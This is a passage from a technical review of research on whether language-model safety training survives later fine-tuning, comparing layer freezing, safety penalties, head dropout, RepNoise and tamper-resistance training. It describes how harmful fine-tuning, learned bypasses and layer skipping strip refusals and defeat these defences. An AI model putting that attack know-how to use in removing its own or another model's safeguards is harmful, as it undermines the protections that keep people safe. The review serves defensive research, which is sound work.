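Li, Yao and colleagues located a group of middle "safety layers" and proposed freezing them during fine-tuning, a method called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). They tested it on ordinary instruction data and on backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. According to slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, models trained with SPPFT gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and performed similarly on the new task.

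In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) froze the layers nearest the input instead. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that undermine refusal, then measured the jailbreak rate (the share of harmful requests the model answered).

| Layers frozen | Jailbreak rate after 10 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Bottom 3 | 79.6% |
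| Bottom 6 | 1.2% |

Counting from zero, the bottom six layers are 0 to 5, while SPPFT freezes layers 6 to 14 in the same model. Freezing the bottom six therefore preserved refusal almost completely without covering any of the published safety layers. The two methods were tested on different training data, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that the best layers to freeze aren't necessarily the ones localisation identifies.

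Zheng and colleagues use this as evidence of "spurious forgetting", in which a model stops applying an ability it still has, and do not offer it as a defence against attackers. The ten examples lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals raised it back to about 99%. Similarly, a little training after unlearning restores much more of what was unlearned than the training examples cover.

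They studied the effect more closely in a model they trained from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people. After the model had learned to answer questions about these people, they trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Yet fine-tuning on half of the old questions restored its accuracy on the other half almost completely. Freezing the bottom layers while the model learned the new people raised its final accuracy on the old ones from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data worked better, raising it to 77%.

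Their theoretical argument for freezing uses a simplified network of L linear layers. If training changes each layer by at most ε, the output shifts by at most

L · ε · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · ‖input‖

where δ limits the size of each layer's weights. Freezing some layers reduces the number that contribute to the shift. But every layer contributes equally to this bound, so freezing 6 of 32 layers lowers it by only about a fifth, and it would not matter which six. The bound therefore explains neither the fall from 99.8% to 1.2% nor the choice of the bottom layers. That choice rests on measurements of how the weights and activity changed during training.

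### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues had already tried a finer-grained version in 2024. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary, harmless instruction examples. The table shows how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
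|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues found freezing effective only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples and more than half of its weights were frozen. Removing less than 3% of the same model's weights was enough to end refusal. A small set of weights can therefore be necessary for a behaviour even though freezing a far larger set does not preserve it.

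The small benefit may come from training fewer weights rather than from freezing the right ones. The experiment did not test this by freezing a random two-thirds of the model. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Similarly, DPO left GPT-2's toxic value vectors nearly intact and changed the activity that reached them.

### Six models and a hundred harmful examples

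*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a provider can stop a deliberate attacker by freezing the layers that patching identifies. The team fine-tuned six aligned models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 5 to 100 harmful examples. After 100 examples, refusal of harmful requests fell from more than 90% to at most 6% in every model.

To locate the damage, they patched the original model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at one layer, for the prompt and every new token. The resulting hybrid is undamaged up to that layer. The recovery depth is the first measured layer at which the hybrid refuses at least half as often as it does when patched at the last layer.

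Refusals recovered abruptly as the patch moved deeper. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hybrid refused at most 5% of harmful requests when patched at layer 12, but 77% to 91% when patched at layer 15. Although fine-tuning had also changed the upper layers, they could evidently still turn the original activity into a refusal. The layers up to the depth where refusals recovered were therefore the natural ones to protect.

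Lee and colleagues froze all of those layers, so that only the layers above could change, and repeated the fine-tuning. They chose the boundaries from an earlier set of runs, so the Llama boundary was at layer 17 instead of 15. They measured refusal by looking for stock phrases and used a second model, Llama Guard, to classify answers as safe or unsafe. The ranges cover three runs with 100 harmful examples each.

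| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First 18 of 32 | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tülu 3 8B | First 16 of 32 | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | First 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | First 21 of 40 | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
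| Qwen2.5 14B | First 32 of 48 | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | First 40 of 48 | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing half or more of the layers did nothing to preserve explicit refusal in any model. The runs in the table used LoRA, but the result was the same when the researchers trained Llama's weights directly.

Lee and colleagues also retested SPPFT on four models, freezing the layers it had published for each. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, down from at least 93%. Freezing an equally wide group of layers elsewhere gave similar results. Lee and colleagues say the original evaluation used only backdoor and ordinary data, but the slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also list a test with harmful data. If that test was run, the amount or kind of harmful data may explain its better result.

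### Where the damage went

With Llama's first 18 layers frozen, patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal. Refusal recovered only with patches at layer 27 or 28, compared with layer 15 when every layer could change.

Some upward shift in recovery depth was inevitable. The frozen layers are identical in the two models, so patching them changes nothing, and a successful attack must have a recovery depth above the boundary. The size of the shift is more informative. The unrestricted attack's changes above layer 15 could not prevent most refusals when the researchers supplied the original activity at that layer, but the restricted attack's changes above layer 24 could prevent most refusals after the same patch at layer 24. The restricted attack therefore did more than repeat the unrestricted attack's changes to the upper layers.

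The update sizes support the same conclusion. As the researchers raised the boundary, the whole update shrank to 55% and the average update to each trainable matrix grew to 157% of their unrestricted sizes. The recovery depth did not always change with the boundary, though. It stayed at layer 15 when they froze only layers 0 to 5, because the attack could still use the same layers as before.

A test in the opposite direction supports this account. Copying activity at layer 28 from the restricted model into the original Llama model lowered the refusal rate from at least 93% to zero. Copying activity from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 78% to 85%.

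The evidence for relocation is weaker in the other five models, where the researchers tried only one boundary each. The recovery depth was two to nine layers above the boundary, and in some of them it had moved only a few layers. The failure of freezing is well established for all six models, but only Llama shows relocation to a distant part of the network.

Recovery depth also differs from the depth at which the weights change most. In the four models where Lee and colleagues checked this, the update's energy was deeper in the network after 100 examples than after 50, but the average recovery depth was the same. Someone comparing the weights before and after the attack would have inferred a change in location that did not appear in the patching results.

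### What freezing does protect

The same freezes worked much better with smaller amounts of harmful data. The table gives refusal rates for these smaller amounts, along with a control in which the researchers froze the same number of layers at the output end.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Late layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
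| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

In Llama, the protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. In Llama, OLMo and Tülu, the choice of which layers to freeze clearly mattered at these doses. In Yi, either freeze worked, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from having fewer trainable layers. The sixth model, OLMo 2 13B, kept refusing after five or ten examples even without a freeze, so it could not be used to compare the freezes.

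Accidental contamination usually involves a few harmful examples in a larger set. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, 5 of them harmful. The refusal rate was 74% to 92% with the early layers frozen and at most 10% without freezing. The model with frozen layers still learned most of its new task, as its loss on unseen answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing. When 15% of the examples were harmful, freezing preserved only 8% to 14% of refusals.

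The training set had 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones. The experiment can't show whether protection depends on the share of harmful examples or their number. If it depends on the number, a customer with 10,000 training examples could exceed the safe limit at 1% contamination, which would be 100 harmful examples.

After 100 harmful examples, freezing also reduced the number of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe in all six models, while freezing late layers had little such effect in most of them. Across the models, the share of answers that contained no stock refusal but still counted as safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request, called it illegal and gave no help. Counting only refusal phrases misses this caution, but most answers were still unsafe in five of the six models.

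The two OLMo models were harder to damage than the other four when the researchers froze nearly all layers. With only the last layer trainable, 100 harmful examples lowered refusal to at most 13% in those four. Refusal stayed at 66% to 73% in OLMo 2 7B and 90% to 96% in OLMo 2 13B, and none of the 13B model's answers counted as unsafe. With the last two layers trainable, refusal was 33% to 50% in the 7B model and 71% to 78% in the 13B model.

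Restricting which layers can be trained can sometimes limit an attack, but only in narrow cases. All six models, including both OLMo models, lost most of their refusals when only the bottom four layers could change. A provider that freezes only a band of middle layers therefore leaves the layers below it open to attack. A model with one trainable layer may also be of little use to a customer who needs it to learn something new.

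### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree mostly because their models received different amounts of harmful data. Zheng and colleagues saw strong protection after ten harmful examples. Lee and colleagues also saw it in Llama at ten, though with more layers frozen, but it was gone at 25. SPPFT worked most clearly on ordinary and backdoor data and failed when the training set was 100 directly harmful examples.

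The results of Wei and colleagues fit this pattern less well, because fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples made their model less safe despite the freeze. One possible reason is that they froze weights scattered across the whole network. Freezing whole layers from the input upwards keeps the last frozen layer's output exactly the same for any given text. With scattered freezing, changes to trainable weights in the first layer can alter the input to every frozen weight in later layers. The experiments also used different models and data, and none of them compared the two kinds of freeze directly.

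A provider could still freeze layers as an easy precaution against small amounts of harmful data getting into a fine-tuning set by accident, provided it tests how much each model can tolerate. It can't rely on freezing against a customer who chooses how much harmful data to include, because very small amounts were enough to defeat it.

### How trainable layers override frozen ones

The hypothetical refusal model shows why frozen safety weights can stop working without changing. After safety training its score, detector × link + bypass, is 1.2, and it refuses above 1. Suppose the provider now freezes the detector and the link, the two weights that ablation identified. Later training on harmful answers needs only to move the bypass from 0 to −0.3:

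2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9

The model now complies with harmful requests. The detector still responds to harm and the link still passes its signal on, but the bypass cancels part of that signal. The bypass would have appeared irrelevant in an ablation test run before the attack.

In a transformer, a later layer can easily cancel what an earlier one adds to the residual stream. An unfrozen layer before the safety layers can also change the inputs they receive. Ablation identifies the components that refusal currently depends on, but a freeze would have to cover every component that could learn to prevent refusal.

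Some evidence suggests that a model's internal signal distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts survives an attack. Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart in the original models and applied them unchanged to the damaged ones. A randomly chosen harmful prompt still scored higher than a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But pretrained versions of these models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well. The surviving signal may therefore come mainly from pretraining, and it doesn't show that the safety mechanism is intact.

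### The geometry of alignment collapse

Some defences let every layer train but remove the part of each update that lies along safety-sensitive directions. This may be necessary even when the new task is unrelated to safety, such as mathematics. If only a few directions out of billions affect safety, updates for such a task should mostly miss them at first, but Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the updates can still bend towards them as training continues.

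A model with two weights shows how. Let u be an ordinary weight and s a weight to which refusal is sensitive, both starting at zero, and let the loss of the new task be

L = −u · (1 + s)

The gradient for s is −u, which is zero at the start, so a filter that checks only the first gradient would find nothing to remove. But training increases u, which makes the gradient for s nonzero. After a short training time t, u is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λs², where λ measures how sensitive refusal is to s, the damage is about λt⁴/8, so training for twice as long multiplies the damage by about 16.

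For a full network, the movement of the weights θ from their starting point is

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g)g + …

where g is the initial gradient of the new task's loss and ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The second term is the bend. Springer and colleagues show how damage can grow with the fourth power of training time under three conditions: safety is highly sensitive to a few directions, the first gradient almost misses them, and the bend does not. Together they call these the Alignment Instability Condition. Damage of this kind would be almost invisible early in training and then increase rapidly.

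The mathematics is less conclusive than the proposed mechanism because the stated bounds do not by themselves guarantee the fourth-power law. One bound has an error that shrinks only as t³, so for very small t the error can be larger than the t⁴ term. The researchers also assume that the original model satisfies its safety objectives perfectly, although they say weaker conditions are enough.

They tested parts of the theory on models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. To find the sensitive directions, they used the Fisher matrix F, which extends the diagonal Fisher to combinations of weights. In each module, a few directions had far higher values than the rest, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated

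overlap = ΔWᵀ · F · ΔW

where ΔW is the update written as one long vector. When all weights could change, the datasets that did most damage generally produced the highest overlap, with one exception. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear.

The overlap score uses only the finished update, so it can't show whether the update started in a harmless direction and later bent away from it. Measuring the bend directly would have taken too much computation. The experiments therefore support the idea that sensitive directions matter, but they don't test the fourth-power law or the third condition.

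This account explains the failure of a one-time filter better than the failure of freezing. In the two-weight model, freezing s would have protected refusal completely. In the real models, Springer and colleagues found a few dominant directions in the MLP matrices of every layer, so a provider that freezes some layers leaves sensitive directions in the others. But training on harmful examples pushes against refusal from the first step, so bending isn't needed to explain why 100 of them defeat a freeze. Bending is more relevant to accidental damage from harmless data.

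### Penalties on movement at chosen layers

A provider can also allow every layer to change but penalise changes that affect safety. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tried this on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and other problems roughly doubled the rate at which both models gave harmful answers.

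Before training, the researchers calculated a safety direction S for each layer by subtracting the average activity on compliant answers to harmful requests from the average on refusals. During training, they measured how far the layer's activity h had moved along that direction:

d = (h_new − h_original) · S

They then added a term to the ordinary loss, equal to a constant times the average of d² over the chosen layers. The weights can still change freely as long as the activity doesn't move along S.

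| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 3B model | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Harmful answers, 7B model | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Accuracy on graduate science questions, 3B | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy on graduate science questions, 7B | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

In the larger model, a penalty on layers 15 to 19 was enough to restore safety, and including too many layers made safety worse. In the smaller model, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated movement in those layers, but safety did not recover. Activity in later layers still moved along the safety direction, and safety returned only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32.

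Zhu, Zhao and colleagues say that in the smaller model, layers not covered by the penalty compensated for it. This result resembles the relocation in Llama, but the later layers changed only about as much as they had without a penalty. The penalty may simply have failed to prevent a change that would have happened anyway.

The penalty may also have blocked some of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. In the larger model, safety improved because the model used long reasoning less often, and accuracy on science questions fell below its original level. Results on competition mathematics were mixed. The evidence is also limited to a few settings. In the Gemma, Ministral and larger Qwen models the researchers checked, training on reasoning data did not both weaken safety and preserve reasoning. The researchers did not test the penalty against harmful training data.

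Providers could instead repair a model after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest directions from each matrix's update, which restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models after short attacks. In Llama, longer training reduced the repaired model's refusal to about a third of its original level, and an attack designed to defeat the repair reduced it to zero. A detector calibrated on harmless updates flagged only 3 of 14 cases in which the repair failed.

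A provider that knows which layers are safety-sensitive can also use them to choose training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, rated training examples by whether the activity they produced in one such layer was closer to the activity for harmful answers or for refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 examples rated closest to harmful answers, all from an ordinary instruction set, raised attack success from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random examples. Fine-tuning can therefore accidentally weaken a model's safety even when the data contains nothing visibly harmful.

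Filtering specialised datasets with this rating helped only modestly. After training on code, medicine or mathematics, attack success was up to six percentage points lower than with random selection, and in some cases it was no lower. Filtering avoids one weakness of freezing because it removes some of the examples that would weaken refusal before any layer can learn from them to override it.

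## Confining or spreading the alignment update itself

A developer who wants alignment to survive later fine-tuning can choose which weights the original safety training may change. Confining that training to a few weights might preserve more of the model's general ability, because most of the network would stay as it was. The provider would also know exactly which weights to protect later. The argument for spreading the update across many components is that if each can produce a refusal, the model will still refuse after losing a few of them.

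A confined update might preserve more of the model's ability than a spread-out one and also be easier to disable. But knowing which weights to protect may not help much. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, fine-tuning the others still undid refusal.

### Safety training with rank-one matrices

Safety training often harms reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, 2025) trained three such models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. Training every weight made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and code. Training only rank-one LoRA matrices in the MLPs made them about as safe, and they still reasoned nearly as well as before.

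The full update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, although earlier work had found that a single direction can control refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that full training changes many directions that reasoning needs and refusal doesn't. In their simplified linear model, the loss on the original task after LoRA training is at most about

C · Δ / d

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, Δ is how far the adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs, and d is the stable rank of the original task's weight matrix. If the adapter has two ranks to spare, the loss is at most 2% of C when d is 100, but it can reach half of C when d is 4.

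They also prove that full fine-tuning forgets the original task completely, but only after a very long run. In their model, the new task's data contain only noise along the directions that the original task uses. If that noise is a tenth as strong as the new task's signal, training erases the old directions 100 times more slowly than it learns the new ones. A short run would leave the old directions almost intact, so the theorem probably exaggerates LoRA's advantage.

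LoRA did not offer a good compromise in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training. This fits the theory if following instructions takes fewer dimensions than reasoning. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it. The model was also far smaller than the others.

In the 14-billion-weight model, training 16 middle layers out of 48 worked almost as well as training all 48, and better than training 16 earlier or later layers. This result only roughly identifies the useful layers, because the three groups overlap and only layers 21 to 24 belong to the middle group alone. All these tests measured safety right after training, so they don't show whether a rank-one update survives further fine-tuning.

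### Choosing heads or units

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, used one training recipe on different sets of attention heads. They first gave each head a conflict score:

½ · (1 − cos(g_safety, g_general)) · exp(G − S)

The two g terms are the head's gradients for refusing harmful prompts and for answering general questions. G is the head's rank, from 0 to 1, by how much ablating it changes general accuracy, and S is the same rank for refusal. A head scores high if its two gradients oppose each other and general ability depends on it more than refusal does.

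The researchers then trained LoRA matrices for the query weights of either all the heads or only a quarter of them. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of general ability and the average share of harmful prompts the model resisted on three safety tests.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Safety | Qwen2.5 7B, general | Safety | Mistral 7B, general | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
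| None | 66.1% | 67.2% | 76.9% | 57.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.8% | 90.6% | 49.9% | 88.7% | 26.1% | 73.0% |
| Random quarter | 57.8% | 94.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% | 30.9% | 66.1% |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0% | 91.8% | 54.8% | 77.3% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3% | 92.6% | 73.3% | 81.5% | 32.5% | 65.1% |

Training only the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict preserved much more general ability than training every head. But training a random quarter gave 74% to 88% of that advantage, so most of it came from training fewer heads. Choosing the lowest-conflict heads added only two to four points over a random choice, although choosing the wrong heads could do considerable harm.

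In Qwen and Mistral, training a quarter of the heads also improved safety less than training them all, which may partly explain why these models kept more ability. Llama is a clearer case because training a quarter of its heads improved both scores.

The damage from training every head also depends on how the gradients are combined. Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with PCGrad, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. Training all of Qwen's heads then left general ability at 74.1%, almost the same as the 74.2% from training only the lowest-conflict quarter, though safety was three points lower. A developer may therefore avoid much of the damage without confining the update. Cai and colleagues did not test how the models behaved after further fine-tuning.

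The 2024 version of the *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* trained only the 20% of units judged redundant in the pretrained model, which it called an "alignment budget". The aim was to align the model without using the parts that its other abilities need. The training data was Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the experiment tested alignment in the broad sense rather than refusal. The paper did not test whether this model stayed aligned under later fine-tuning.

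### Training the bottom or top layers

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used DPO on human-style preferences to train only one or three layers at either end of Llama 3.1 8B. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Layers trained | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
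| None (before DPO) | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1 | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Top 3 | 4.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom 1 | 14.9% | 24.8% |
| Bottom 3 | 16.4% | 25.3% |
| All | 20.2% | 26.2% |

Training only the bottom layer produced most of the improvement of full training. One likely reason is that a change there alters the input to every later layer, while a change at the top affects only the last step of the computation. All the partial runs used the same learning rate, so the top layers might have done better with a different one.

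This doesn't necessarily conflict with the better results that Xue and Mirzasoleiman got from middle layers. Their group of early layers began at layer 5, so it left out the lowest layers. They also trained rank-one matrices to produce refusals, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained whole layers on general preferences.

Zhu and colleagues did not fine-tune these models further, and safety training in the bottom layers may not last. In Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments, training only the bottom four layers on harmful examples removed most refusals in all six models. This suggests that the bottom layers, where alignment is easiest to learn, may also be among the easiest places to undo it.

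Zhu and colleagues also confined alignment to a layer that the original model doesn't have. They copied the bottom layer, set the copy so that it initially changed nothing, and trained only the copy. In Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 45.1% on Arena-Hard, against 45.5% for full training, with about 3% as many trainable weights. A user can then mix the model's logits with and without the new layer:

λ · logits_with + (1 − λ) · logits_without

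Setting λ to 0.5 lowers the score to 30.5%, and setting it to 0 restores the unaligned model, which scores 8.3%. The design was meant to make alignment adjustable, but this would be a serious weakness for refusal training, because anyone with the weights could remove the refusals by skipping one layer.

### Attention-head dropout

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried instead to spread safety across more heads. They first ranked the heads of four chat models by how strongly each head's output lay along the refusal direction at the last token of a harmful prompt. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. Ablating the top 50 of Llama 3's 1,024 heads made it answer a request it had refused.

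Their remedy, attention-head dropout (AHD), randomly disables heads during safety training. For each head, the software draws a random number m and multiplies the head's output by

m / (1 − p)

where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output the same. The researchers set p to 0.5 on harmful prompts and to 0 on ordinary ones. If refusal depends on one head, that head is missing half the time and the loss stays high. If any of five heads can produce a refusal alone, all five are missing only about 3% of the time. Training therefore rewards backup.

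Huang and colleagues applied this to models that were already aligned. They collected each model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions and to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, then trained it on those answers for ten passes. Answers to the harmful instructions had a weight of 0.2 in the loss, and answers to the ordinary ones had a weight of 0.8. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they ablated more heads, and the models resisted jailbreak prompts far better. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after AHD.

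| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

General ability changed little, and the models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests that looked dangerous. But the experiment lacked a control trained on the same data without dropout. Training on a model's own answers has an expected gradient of zero, which suggests the control might have changed little. However, ten passes over a small fixed set could make its refusals more certain, so running the control would show how much dropout contributed.

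The flatter ablation curve is also ambiguous. The training never disabled the MLPs, so the model may have learned to rely more on MLPs and less on attention heads. Ablating heads would then do less damage even if refusal were no more widely spread across the heads.

Huang and colleagues tested the effects of disabling heads and using jailbreak prompts. They did not test later fine-tuning, which could train a bypass that cancels the refusal signal. If two heads each add 1.2 to a refusal score with a threshold of 1, the bypass must subtract 1.4 to bring the score down to the threshold. With only one head, it would need to subtract 0.2. Backup heads therefore mean the attacker must train a larger bypass, but they don't rule out the attack.

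### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed a defence specifically against later harmful fine-tuning. The method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information that an attacker would need to bring harmful answers back. It minimises

L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. L_noise measures, at each layer, how far the model's activity on harmful text is from random noise. Subtracting L_harmful makes harmful answers less likely. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

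Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama 2 7B Chat and then fine-tuned the model on harmful answers. After 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, a classifier gave its answers an average harmfulness score of 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model. Extra training on refusals gave no protection. Scores on standard tests of general ability fell by no more than 0.02.

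They also froze parts of the model while applying RepNoise, then ran the same attacks with every layer trainable. This tests whether the location of the RepNoise update affects how well it survives the attacks.

| Layers frozen during RepNoise | 1,000 harmful examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, double learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
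| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The three groups of layers are almost equal in size, so the difference between them comes from their position. When the bottom layers are frozen, their activity on harmful text still carries information that later fine-tuning can use. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that removing harmful information has to begin in the lower layers.

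The results support that conclusion for RepNoise, but they don't show that a durable update must cover every layer. Confining RepNoise to the first 20 layers worked about as well as applying it to all 32. Freezing only the last layer ruined the defence against 10,000 examples, while freezing the last 12 did not. This is puzzling because the first version could train every layer that the second could. The difference may come from chance or from the settings, since Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise is sensitive to them.

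The table also gives harmfulness only after the attacks, so it doesn't rule out that some of the partly frozen models had learned the defence less well before them. None of the versions used a random set of weights.

Rosati and colleagues could also defeat RepNoise with higher learning rates and more data, or by attacking with a different set of harmful questions. In a later test by other researchers, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time after fine-tuning attacks on a RepNoise model.

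### Training against simulated attacks

That test comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, who proposed tampering attack resistance (TAR). At each step of training, they fine-tune a copy of the model on an attacker's data, typically for 64 steps, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then adjust the original weights to minimise

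λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights of the copy after the simulated attack, L_safety is its safety loss, and L_retain preserves general ability. Calculating the exact gradient through all the attack's steps would be expensive, so they treat the attack as a fixed shift of the weights.

TAR protected refusal only slightly. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for Llama 3 8B with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. It was better at suppressing hazardous knowledge. After up to 26 kinds of attack, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% after RMU unlearning and 70.5% with no defence. But TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

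Protection was also less reliable against LoRA attacks and some learning rates that Tamirisa and colleagues had not used in training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks defeat both TAR and SEAM, a newer defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

TAR doesn't limit which weights training can change, so its results aren't evidence for either confining or spreading the alignment update. They do show that a developer can train directly for resistance to fine-tuning, rather than relying on how the update is distributed across the weights.

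### A fair comparison

To find out whether the arrangement matters, researchers would need to train several versions of one base model with the same loss and safety data, and vary only what can change:

| What safety training can change | What the version would test |
|---|---|
| All weights | The usual method |
| 5% of weights, chosen for their effect on refusal | Whether a well-chosen small set lasts longer |
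| 5% of weights, chosen at random across the network | Whether any benefit comes only from the small size |
| 5% of weights, all in one group of layers | Whether concentration matters when size is equal |
| Weights that changed in an ordinary run | Whether the natural update is enough |
| All weights, with head dropout | Whether backup survives fine-tuning |

The random version is essential because random sets have sometimes worked as well as chosen ones in unlearning, and a random quarter of the heads produced most of the effect in Cai and colleagues' work. The version restricted to naturally changed weights would extend Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment, which did not test durability.

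All the versions should start with the same refusal rate and general ability. Researchers could train each for a different length of time and compare the checkpoints that match. They should also match how probable each model makes a refusal, because models with the same refusal rate can have different margins. If the threshold for refusing is 1, models with refusal scores of 1.2 and 2.4 both refuse, but the second has a much larger margin. If a version can't reach the common starting point, that is a drawback of its mask, and researchers can't compare its durability fairly.

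Every version would then receive the same further training, with all weights trainable and an increasing number of harmful examples, such as 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. A separate series would use harmless data. Each attack should cover several random seeds and several learning rates, since one rate may suit some versions better than others. The main result would be the number of harmful examples needed to halve the refusal rate. Repeating the attacks with the safety-trained weights frozen would test whether a confined update is easier to preserve. Ablation and jailbreak tests should have separate scores.

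Two existing experiments each cover part of this design. Cai and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of heads, including a random one, but did not fine-tune the resulting models or match them for safety. Rosati and colleagues applied the same later attacks, but to a special defence and without a random mask. So there is no direct evidence on whether a confined refusal update outlasts a spread one that starts out equally strong. A first test that would take little compute is to fine-tune the models of Cai and colleagues on a few harmful examples.
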